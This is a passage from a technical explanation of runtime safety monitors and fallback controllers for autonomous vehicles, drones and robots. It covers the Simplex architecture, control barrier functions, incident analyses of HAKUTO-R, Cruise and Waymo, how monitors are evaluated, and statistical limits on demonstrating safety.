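Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more faults. If each monitor flags 1% of healthy frames and 90% of faulty ones, and they err independently, both flag 0.01% of healthy frames and 81% of faulty ones. Two monitors that use the same camera are unlikely to err independently, so they will agree on more false alarms than this.

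## Deciding what the system does after an alarm

After an alarm, a machine can ignore the suspect sensor, slow down, switch to a simpler controller, stop, or call a person. Each response is safe in some circumstances and dangerous in others.

| Response | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a sensor | An independent source measures the same quantity | The sensor was right, or nothing can replace it |
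| Slow down | The danger falls with speed, as in haze | An aircraft needs its speed to stay up |
| Switch controller | The simpler controller can still recover | The switch comes too late, or both controllers use the same bad data |
| Stop | The machine can rest where it is | It is in the air, in the path of a fire engine or on top of someone |
| Call a person | The machine can wait safely for an answer | Seconds matter, the network is down or many machines call at once |

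Slowing down greatly shortens the distance a car needs to stop. The car in the earlier braking example needs 90 m from 30 m/s, but about 26 m from 15 m/s.

Stopping after an alarm may not be the safest response, and some systems can't do it. The car industry calls the state that a car should reach after a failure a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable, stopped condition, and that the risk need not be minimal. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its fallback may be to circle in clear air, and a spacecraft's may be to enter a safe orbit.

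### A complex controller with a simple one behind it

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a design called Simplex, which lets engineers use a controller that they can't fully verify. This controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A second controller does only what safety requires and is simple enough to verify. A switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still return the machine to safety. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, writes that the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the other.

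*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on Sha's paper, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer can verify a slow sorting method but not a fast one. The program can sort a list with the fast method and then pass the result to the slow one. If the fast method worked, the slow one has almost nothing to do, and if it failed, the list still ends up in order. The slides also cite the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

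Engineers who use this design with a learned main controller have to verify only the simple controller and the switch. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, this verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they update the main controller.

The ASTM standard *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), written mainly for drones, covers such designs under the name run-time assurance. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values. A safety monitor then selects whether the "complex function" or a verified recovery function controls the aircraft. The monitor uses two limits, one inside the other. The recovery function takes over if the aircraft crosses the inner limit, and the whole arrangement has failed if the aircraft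 crosses the outer one.

ASTM uses "coverage" to mean the conditions in which the arrangement works, not the share of failures that a monitor catches. If $D_{M}$ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF}$ the set in which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the coverage is the overlap:

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_{M}.$$

For example, a drone's monitor might work anywhere over a city, while its recovery function, a vertical landing, is safe only over open ground. The standard then forbids relying on the monitor and recovery function together anywhere else.

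The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, the ground-avoidance system described earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They prohibited automatic recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit the system might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

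### The switching rule

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A robot moving at 2 m/s towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything. But if it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop, so the state is not recoverable.

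For a robot at distance $d$ from a wall, moving towards it at speed $v$ and able to brake at rate $b$, the recoverable set is

$$R = \left\{(d, v) : d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}\right\}.$$

Checking whether the robot is in $R$ now is not enough, because it keeps moving until the next check. The switch has to consider the reachable set, which contains every state that the main controller could bring about in one cycle of length $T$. The main controller may keep control only if

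$$\text{Reach}_T(d, v) \subseteq R.$$

Suppose the robot's top speed is 2 m/s and the switch checks every 0.1 seconds. The robot covers 0.2 m between checks, so the simple controller must take over if the wall is less than 2.2 m away. A switch that tested only the current state would leave the main controller in charge at 2.1 m. By the next check the robot would be 1.9 m away, and even with full braking it would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

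ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. The table adds invented but plausible allowances for the robot.

| Allowance | Total distance needed |
|---|---|
| Braking from 2 m/s | 2.0 m |
| One 0.1 s cycle | 2.2 m |
| 0.2 s for the brakes to act | 2.6 m |
| An error of up to 0.3 m in the measured distance | 2.9 m |
| A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, in place of the wall | 6.4 m |

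*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) handles moving obstacles by computing reachable sets for both vehicles while they drive and switching controllers if the sets overlap. It assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. Under the same assumption, the robot would drive to within 2.9 m of a person standing still. If the person then stepped towards it, the robot could still be moving when they collided.

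The braking rate is another assumption. On a wet floor that allowed only 0.5 m/s², a robot that began braking 2 m from the wall would hit it at 1.4 m/s.

Few machines have a recoverable set as simple as this one. Engineers can compute in advance a region from which the simple controller provably never leaves the admissible states. Such regions are often much smaller than the true recoverable set, so the switch interrupts the main controller more often than necessary. Alternatively, the machine can simulate its own recovery at every cycle and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at rest or in a holding circle. This needs less work in advance, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule is limited by how well engineers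 can describe the recoverable set. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design this rule for each use.

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. As the braking robot slows, it needs less room for another cycle, so the switch may return control to the main controller before the robot has stopped. The main controller then drives on towards the wall, and the switch acts again. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out the brakes and makes the ride unpleasant. A latched switch avoids chatter by keeping the simple controller in charge until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

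### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the all-or-nothing switch with a gradual correction. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and limit how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

The machine's maximum allowed speed toward the edge decreases as it gets closer. At each cycle, a filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the main controller requested.

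For the robot, $h$ can be the distance left over after braking, $d - v^2/(2b)$. With $b = 1$ m/s² and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the condition limits the robot's acceleration $u$ to

$$u \le \frac{h}{v} - 1.$$

At 2 m/s and 4 m from the wall, the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At 3 m it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 2 m it must brake fully. A real robot would also need the allowances in the table. The correction is smoother than a switch and avoids chatter, but it usually takes more computing.

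### The proof depends on knowing the state

Both methods need the correct distance to the wall. If learned perception software reports 5 m when the true distance is 2 m, or misses the wall altogether, the switch will leave the main controller in charge. The proof that the simple controller can stop in time remains valid but doesn't apply to the robot's actual situation.

One remedy is to allow for errors in the estimated state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) tightens the safety condition according to the worst such error, and explores how to derive that error from the density of the training data. This can work when an estimated distance is off by 10%. It helps less when the network misses an obstacle, because there is no estimate to correct.

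ASTM takes a stricter approach and lets the recovery function use only data that the input manager has checked. A perception network's raw output doesn't qualify, so the simple controller needs some other way to detect obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper co-written by Sha, describe one for cars. It uses lidar and a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

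$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ here depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for $k$ and 0.1 m for $b$, the guarantee for an obstacle half a metre high begins at 40 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 22 m/s, ignoring reaction time. For a person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, the guarantee begins at 20 m and the safe speed falls to about 15 m/s.

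In the earlier version of this design, Perception Simplex, the safety software could only stop the car completely. Bansal and colleagues let it first request a new plan from the main software, within stated limits. Their proof that the final action is safe is only a few lines long, because the system carries out an action only if it has passed a check or is the verified fallback. The difficulty is in meeting the proof's assumptions that the check never passes an unsafe action, that a safe action always exists, and that the car stays within the conditions for which its designers verified the safety software. The detector also establishes only that an obstacle exists, not what it is.

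Crenshaw worked on a laboratory testbed whose cars sometimes collided because the vision system got their positions wrong. In the revised version, the vision system also reports its confidence in each position, and other software stops a car when that confidence is too low. This works only if the confidence is low when the position is wrong.

### HAKUTO-R and the rejected altitude

The Japanese company ispace lost its HAKUTO-R lunar lander on 26 April 2023 after the software stopped using an altitude sensor that was working correctly. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander crossed a crater rim and the ground below dropped by about 3 km. The gap between the measurement and the software's own estimate was larger than expected, so a filter treated the sensor as faulty and blocked its readings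 from then on.

The estimated altitude reached zero when the lander was still about 5 km up. It had slowed to less than 1 m/s for touchdown, and at that speed the rest of the descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. It ran out of fuel and fell. SpaceNews reports that it hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

The filter worked as its designers intended. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said they had included it to make the control system more robust against a sensor failure. But without the laser rangefinder, the software had to rely on an altitude calculated from an inertial measurement unit, which senses the lander's own motion and can't detect a change in the ground below.

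The filter was a residual test, so it was only as reliable as the prediction it used. ispace had originally planned to land on a plain with few craters, but moved the landing site to Atlas Crater after the critical design review in February 2021. After the crash, it found that its simulations had not adequately represented the terrain on the new route.

### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

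A technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, traces the second movement to a wrong diagnosis. The software had stopped tracking the pedestrian accurately before the impact and classified the crash as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software rejected the stopping place and drove on.

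According to Koopman's account, Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The software carried out the pull-over manoeuvre, a safety measure, as designed, but it was wrong for the situation. The taxi finally stopped because the pedestrian's body was holding back the wheels, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded mode. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

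Remote staff could not have prevented the movement, because the taxi was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that the software had enough recent evidence of a pedestrian collision to require at least a remote worker's permission before moving. Exponent compares the taxi with an alert human driver, who would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without investigating.

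### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo says it introduced the procedure of asking a person for confirmation as a precaution during its early deployment, and that the procedure had been effective in smaller outages. But the power cut of 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and caused the backlog of confirmation requests described earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

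The hypothetical fleet of 500 cars from the previous section shows how this kind of delay can grow. In a power cut, each car requests help after every six minutes of driving, and each answer takes an operator one minute. With 20 operators, the fleet gets 20 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 25 minutes on average. It drives for six of those minutes and is stopped for the other 19, so about 380 of the 500 cars are stopped at any time.

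The stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, according to Stanford CIS. It notes that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat every car as a separate case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks, and that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire.

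Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. That should reduce requests for human checks, but it also removes some of the checks that Waymo had added as a precaution.

### What an assessor should check

If software can reject a sensor, an assessor should ask what would make it accept the sensor again. A broken rangefinder's readings may freeze or jump about instead of changing in step with the machine's motion, so software could readmit the sensor partly on the basis of a run of readings that match the motion. It would also need other evidence, because a sensor with a constant error would pass that test. HAKUTO-R's software had such evidence, since its estimated altitude was zero but the lander had not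 touched the ground. A simulation in which the sensor is right and the estimate is wrong would show whether the machine can recover.

The second source must be independent of the first. Two cameras in the same fog are not independent, and neither is a collision classifier that relies on the tracking software that has just lost the pedestrian. The assessor can trace each source to its sensor, map and software to find anything the two sources share. The second source must also measure the right quantity, which the lander's inertial unit did not.

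Designers should also consider what each fallback would do if the diagnosis behind it were wrong. After a crash, an unnecessary emergency stop blocks a lane, but pulling over when the car should have stayed put may drag someone. If the software can't tell which kind of crash has occurred, the car should stay still by default, unless it has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

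Finally, the assessor should find out what happens if the whole fleet needs the fallback at once. A power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty update can affect every car within minutes. The operator should test the peak load with the mobile network down, and each car needs a last resort that requires no remote help. If 500 cars pull over, they need 500 places to park that don't block an emergency route. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

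## Testing the monitor before it is relied on

Before a monitor goes into service, its developers need to know how many dangerous failures it will catch and how often it will stop the machine needlessly. The scores researchers usually publish give little information about either.

The most common measure is AUROC, which is the same as the AUC reported earlier for robot failure detectors. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the share of healthy frames flagged, as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. It therefore averages over every threshold, including many that no developer would use. Suppose a developer can accept false flags on 0.1% of healthy frames. Monitor A catches 60% of failures at that setting, then improves steadily and reaches 100% only when it flags everything. Monitor B catches nothing until it flags 1% of healthy frames, but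 catches every failure once it flags 3%. The AUROC is about 0.80 for A and 0.98 for B, even though B catches no failures at the developer's setting.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos make the same point about sensor records, where anomalies are so rare that only a small part of the ROC curve matters. One detector in their example has an AUROC of 0.97 but misses two anomalies.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

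A test can also measure the wrong ability. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses errors on familiar ones. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues compared two monitors in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Both monitored a network that classifies small photographs, some of which the team had brightened or darkened. The monitor that used features from a separate autoencoder was much better at rejecting the altered photographs than the one that used the network's own features.

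Both monitors look worse when judged by the network's errors. The autoencoder monitor caught 57% of the wrong answers but also rejected 45% of the right ones. The other monitor caught 23% of the wrong answers and rejected 23% of the right ones, so it did no better than rejecting 23% of the photographs at random.

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that take the consequences of a monitor's decisions into account. Let $R^S$ be a score for how safe the machine is after a prediction, and $R^M$ a score for how much of its mission it completes. The subscript $f$ stands for the network alone, $f,m$ for the network with its monitor, and $*$ for perfect perception. Averaged over the conditions in which the machine works,

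$$\text{SG} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f,m} - R^S_f\right], \quad \text{RH} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{*} - R^S_{f,m}\right], \quad \text{AC} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f - R^M_{f,m}\right].$$

Safety gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful work the monitor prevents. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same measures to compare monitors for driving.

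If each of $n$ test images is simply right or wrong, the measures reduce to counts:

$$\text{SG} = \frac{\text{errors caught}}{n}, \quad \text{RH} = \frac{\text{errors missed}}{n}, \quad \text{AC} = \frac{\text{good images rejected}}{n}.$$

SG and RH then add up to the network's error rate, and the monitor's coverage is SG/(SG + RH). The measures are shares of all images, so they depend on the network as well as the monitor. A monitor with 90% coverage has a safety gain of 0.18 if the network is wrong on 20% of images, but only 0.009 if it is wrong on 1%.

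### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used these counts to test their three monitors for a network that finds runways in camera images. They trained the network on synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. After removing images outside the operational design domain (ODD), they had 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They split the data by runway because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak information between the sets.

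The network was YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that can run in real time. The team took a pretrained version and trained it for 20 more rounds. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else as one, or drew a box whose overlap ratio with the true outline was below 0.7. The main test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and the network made errors on about 447 of those images.

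The monitors ran in series. The ODD monitor first applied its limits on position and attitude, then the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor used image statistics, and finally the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor used its boxes. The counts below are calculated from the published shares and rounded.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
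| None | 0 | 447 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 102 | 345 | 352 | 22% |
| OOD | 91 | 356 | 332 | 21% |
| OMS | 88 | 358 | 146 | 38% |
| All three | 215 | 232 | 688 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the good images. Rejecting images at random would have given about 20% in the last column, so the ODD and OOD monitors did little better than chance on this test set. Of the 1,309 images that all three monitors accepted, 18% had errors, compared with 20% before monitoring.

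Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. If the three monitors caught errors independently, they would together catch about 51%, slightly more than they did.

Some of the loss of availability comes from the choice of test images. The ODD monitor has to reject an image taken outside the permitted approach path even if the network finds the runway in it, and the test set contained many such images. A normal landing would probably produce fewer. The team also chose a simple OOD monitor to illustrate the principle, so a better one might do well where this one failed.

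### Corrupted images

In another test, the team corrupted the same 2,212 images in five ways, at three strengths each. The recorded position and attitude did not change, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The table shows some results for the other two monitors, each used alone.

| Corruption | Images with errors | OOD: errors caught | OOD: good images rejected | OMS: errors caught | OMS: good images rejected |
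|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The OOD monitor caught every error in the last two rows because it rejected every image. That is reasonable if such images are rare and the aircraft can abandon the landing, which is why Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable. The OMS monitor missed most errors throughout. The researchers explain that it depends on the network's internal values, which corruption also disturbs, and recommend using an OOD monitor to filter out clearly abnormal images first.

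That filter would not have helped much with medium frosted blur. The blur raised the network's error rate from 20% to 39%, but neither monitor did better than chance at finding the errors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system with too little availability for safety-critical use. They tested only on synthetic images. The public data set also contains real landing footage, but they left it out because the network had been trained only on synthetic images and would have needed further adaptation.

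### From single images to accidents

Guerin and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test how many accidents a monitor prevents, which the results for single images don't show. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with automatic emergency braking, while the team disturbed the camera images with smoke, sun flare, rain, missing pixels and other faults. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The team did 53 runs of 220 frames each.

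The monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors when scored frame by frame, and it wrongly rejected only 6.5% of all frames. But it was less effective at preventing accidents. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in about 15% of runs. The monitor prevented only half of them, and it cut the time the car spent driving by 80%.

The fallback explains most of this difference. One alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a false alarm in the tenth frame lost the remaining 210 frames. At a rate of 6.5%, a false alarm occurs about once every 15 frames. With the same monitor, a fallback that slowed the car and let it continue would have lost much less of the run.

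False alarms can also make a machine less safe. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing spot, and the monitor rejected spots that looked dangerous. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each spot was judged separately, but only about a third when judged by where the drone came down, because rejecting a good spot sometimes left only worse ones. For some images, the monitor made the drone less safe.

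### Flawed benchmarks for sensor data

Engineers who monitor motors and other hardware often choose a method by its score on public sensor records. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found that many of these records are too easy. They solved 316 of the 367 records in a popular Yahoo collection with a single line of code each, such as one that flags any jump larger than a set amount. They chose the best settings for each record using the known answers, so these one-line solutions aren't usable detectors. Even so, a complex network's high score on such data isn't evidence that its complexity helps.

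Many labels also appear to be wrong. In one record from NASA's Curiosity rover, a signal freezes three times in nearly the same way, but only one of the three is labelled as an anomaly. A record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserve the label equally, including Independence Day and a protest march. A detector that found those seven and missed the five labelled ones would score zero. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that the labellers may have had information they did not publish.

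Another flaw is that anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA data often come near the end of a record, perhaps because recording stopped when the machine failed. A program that always flags the last reading would have a good chance of being right. In some NASA test records, a single anomaly makes up more than half of the readings.

Wu and Keogh published a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, with exactly one anomaly in each record. Liu and Paparrizos object that real records usually contain several, and that marking only the most prominent one leaves other suspicious stretches labelled as normal. They also consider easy records useful, because some sophisticated methods fail even on those.

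### How random guesses earn high scores

Point adjustment is a scoring rule that counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. This is sensible because an operator needs only one alarm per fault, but it greatly inflates the usual scores. Suppose readings 5 to 8 in a record of ten are anomalous, and a detector guesses readings 3 and 7. Point adjustment raises its recall from 1/4 to 1 and its precision from 1/2 to 4/5.

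| | Correct flags | False flags | Missed readings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| With adjustment | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Random guessing scores even better when anomalies are longer. In a record of 1,000 readings with one anomaly 100 readings long, a detector that flags 2% of readings at random has an 87% chance of hitting the anomaly. If it does, its adjusted F1 score is typically about 0.92. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), by Kim and colleagues, showed in theory and by experiment that random anomaly scores can match the best published methods under this rule.

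The rule also doesn't penalize delay, since an alarm on the last reading of a fault gets full credit. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter version that counts an anomaly as detected only if the detector flags it within the first $k$ readings. For a safety monitor, $k$ can be set from the time limit in the requirement. A limit of 0.5 seconds at 50 readings a second gives $k = 25$.

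Newer scores are more robust but can still mislead. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them by giving random detectors up to 41 attempts at each of the 250 UCR records and keeping the best. An attempt succeeded if it reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. Between one attempt and 41, the random detectors' success rate rose from 4% of records to 60% under AUROC, but only from 2% to 8% under VUS-PR, a score based on precision and recall that tolerates small timing errors. Researchers who train a detector many times and publish only the best run benefit from the same effect, so Lyu recommends that they report how many attempts they made.

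VUS-PR has a weakness of its own, because widening the timing tolerance can raise the score by chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score expected from a random detector:

$$V_{\text{adj}} = \frac{V - V_{\text{rand}}}{V_{\text{max}} - V_{\text{rand}}}.$$

A detector that scores 0.6 where guessing scores 0.2 and perfection scores 1 has an adjusted score of 0.5.

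### Simple and deep methods

Liu and Paparrizos built a larger benchmark, TSB-AD, with 1,070 checked records from 40 data sets, and used VUS-PR to compare 40 detection methods. On single-sensor records, the best method was a form of principal component analysis applied to short stretches of data, and more than half of the top 12 methods were statistical. Neural networks did better on multi-sensor records, where a fairly simple convolutional network was among the best. Foundation models were good at finding single odd readings but poor at finding long anomalies.

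Simple methods remained competitive in 2026. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) predict each reading as a weighted sum of previous readings and use the squared error as the anomaly score. A standard formula gives the best weights without the repeated adjustments a neural network needs. They report that this method matches or beats leading deep detectors with far less computing. They explain this partly by showing that, for a broad class of smooth or periodic signals with random noise, the best prediction is a weighted sum of recent readings, so a deeper model cannot improve on it. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) is more favourable to neural networks, finding that they perform better when overlapping stretches of data are handled better, though its top performers were also light models that took about a second to train and run.

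*HieraNTP* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for a complex method. Its system predicts a signal at six time scales and keeps thousands of measures of the prediction error. A second model then learns which combinations of these measures indicate an anomaly. The system's VUS-PR score on TSB-AD was 12% higher than that of the best earlier method for single sensors and 15.5% higher for multiple sensors. However, the second model learns from labelled anomalies, which a new machine doesn't have. The system also uses the whole record to assess each moment, including later readings, so in this form it can't raise an alarm while the machine is running.

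An engineer choosing a monitor should compare the candidates with a linear prediction and a limit check, using data from the machine to be monitored.

### A test procedure

The motorway car described earlier has a monitor that must warn the driver of glare or haze within 0.5 seconds in 99.5% of cases. Its test team should draw its test faults from the hazard analysis, because a standard set of image corruptions may leave out the ones that matter. For this car, the list might include low sun, haze, dust, dirt on the lens and a frozen image. The team should test each fault at several strengths, since a mild fault can be harder to detect than a severe one and still hide a lorry.

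The next step is fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault into a running system, for instance by altering its images, freezing a sensor or delaying a message. This should be done in a closed-loop simulation, where an alarm changes what the car does and therefore what its cameras record next. The team runs each scenario twice from the same starting conditions, once with the monitor and once without.

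Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenarios end in a collision without the monitor, and none would if perception were perfect. The monitor prevents 91 of these collisions but causes three new ones by braking needlessly in front of other traffic. If each collision counts as a loss of 1, the safety gain per scenario is 0.088 and the residual hazard is 0.012. A team that counted only the original 100 collisions would miss the three that the monitor caused.

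The team must test the monitor on data from different places or machines than the data used to build it. For a car this means different roads, and for a bearing monitor, different motors. Two recordings of one motor share its particular hum, so a monitor may learn to recognize that motor instead of signs of wear. The team should also finalize the threshold and every other setting before it opens the test data. If it adjusts them afterwards, it needs new test data.

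The team should then report all results at that threshold and include detection delay. Suppose the team injects 200 faults, and the monitor raises an alarm within 0.5 seconds for 190 of them, later for six and never for four. Its coverage is 95%, not 98%, because the six late alarms don't meet the requirement. A simulator helps because it records exactly when each fault began. The team should measure the delay on the car's own computer while its other software is running, since a desktop may be much faster.

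Some types of fault should be kept out of the tuning altogether, because a monitor that catches the faults it was tuned on can still miss others. In the runway results, a team that had tuned its OOD monitor on noise and defocus blur would have seen it catch every error when those faults were at medium strength, but miss 84% of the errors under medium frosted blur. For the car, one group of engineers could tune the monitor on haze, glare and dust while another prepares tests with raindrops, an insect on the lens and a cracked cover. Once the tuning team changes the monitor in response to those tests, these faults no longer count as unseen.

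Runs with injected faults contain little healthy driving, so the false alarm limit needs a separate test on long recordings of ordinary journeys.

### What simulation cannot show

A simulator can measure a monitor's coverage of each fault, but overall coverage also depends on how often each fault occurs on real roads, which only service records can show. If a monitor catches 99.9% of failures caused by haze and 80% of those caused by dirt, its overall coverage is about 98% when haze causes nine failures in ten, and about 90% when the two cause equal numbers.

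The simulator also contains only the scenes and faults that somebody programmed. The simulations for the HAKUTO-R lander, for example, did not adequately represent the terrain on its route.

Simulated faults may also be easier to detect than real ones. Software can add haze by fading the whole picture evenly, while real haze thickens with distance and may leave the nearest stretch of road sharp. A monitor that measures overall contrast would detect the even fading more easily. Simulations simplify how the machine and people behave, too. In the CARLA experiment the car stopped from one frame to the next, which no real car can do. A simulated driver cannot show how long real drivers take to notice a silent yellow message.

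Physical tests can narrow some of these gaps. Engineers can smear dirt on a real lens, drive towards a dummy vehicle on a closed track in low sun, or make a drone shed a propeller in a wind tunnel. They can then recreate each test in the simulator and compare the monitor's scores. If real dirt raises the score by one standard deviation and simulated dirt raises it by three, the simulated coverage and delay for that fault are too optimistic. Physical tests are slow, though, and some faults are too dangerous to cause on purpose. For those, the simulation may be the only test available before the machine enters service.

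## How much evidence a safety claim needs

The developers of the motorway car described earlier will accept at most one collision with a hidden vehicle per 10 million hours of driving. Simulation alone can't establish a rate that low. The developers could instead drive the car until they had enough evidence, and a short calculation shows how long that would take.

### The rule of three

Suppose that dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of getting through $n$ hours without one is

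$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda n}.$$

This falls to 5% when $\lambda n = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After $n$ hours without a failure, the developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 95% means that a car with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that the car is safe enough also depends on what the developers knew before the test, so it may not be 95%.

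To support a claim of at most one failure in 10 million hours, a developer needs 30 million hours of operation without a failure. Running day and night, one car would take about 3,400 years to collect those hours, and 1,000 cars would take 3.4 years. If an update changes how the car behaves, the count starts again. If that happens every month, the 1,000 cars collect about 730,000 hours on each version, which can only support a claim of at most one failure in 243,000 hours.

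The car also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A car that fails once every 10 million hours on average has a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test, and one that is ten times safer still has a 26% chance. A single failure raises the required test time from 30 million hours to 47 million, and a second raises it to 63 million.

### Why testing alone falls short

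Aircraft software has to meet even stricter targets. In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, so testers would wait over a million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

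Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut: plotting how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extending the line to predict the final version's rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would require running it for about 340,000 years.

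Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, which considered a wider range of evidence, including mathematical models of a system's structure and a record of good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one kind alone, but not claims of ultra-high dependability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems prompted the earlier paper.

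*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. It calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to support each of three kinds of claim with 95% confidence, using American human drivers in 2013 as the benchmark.

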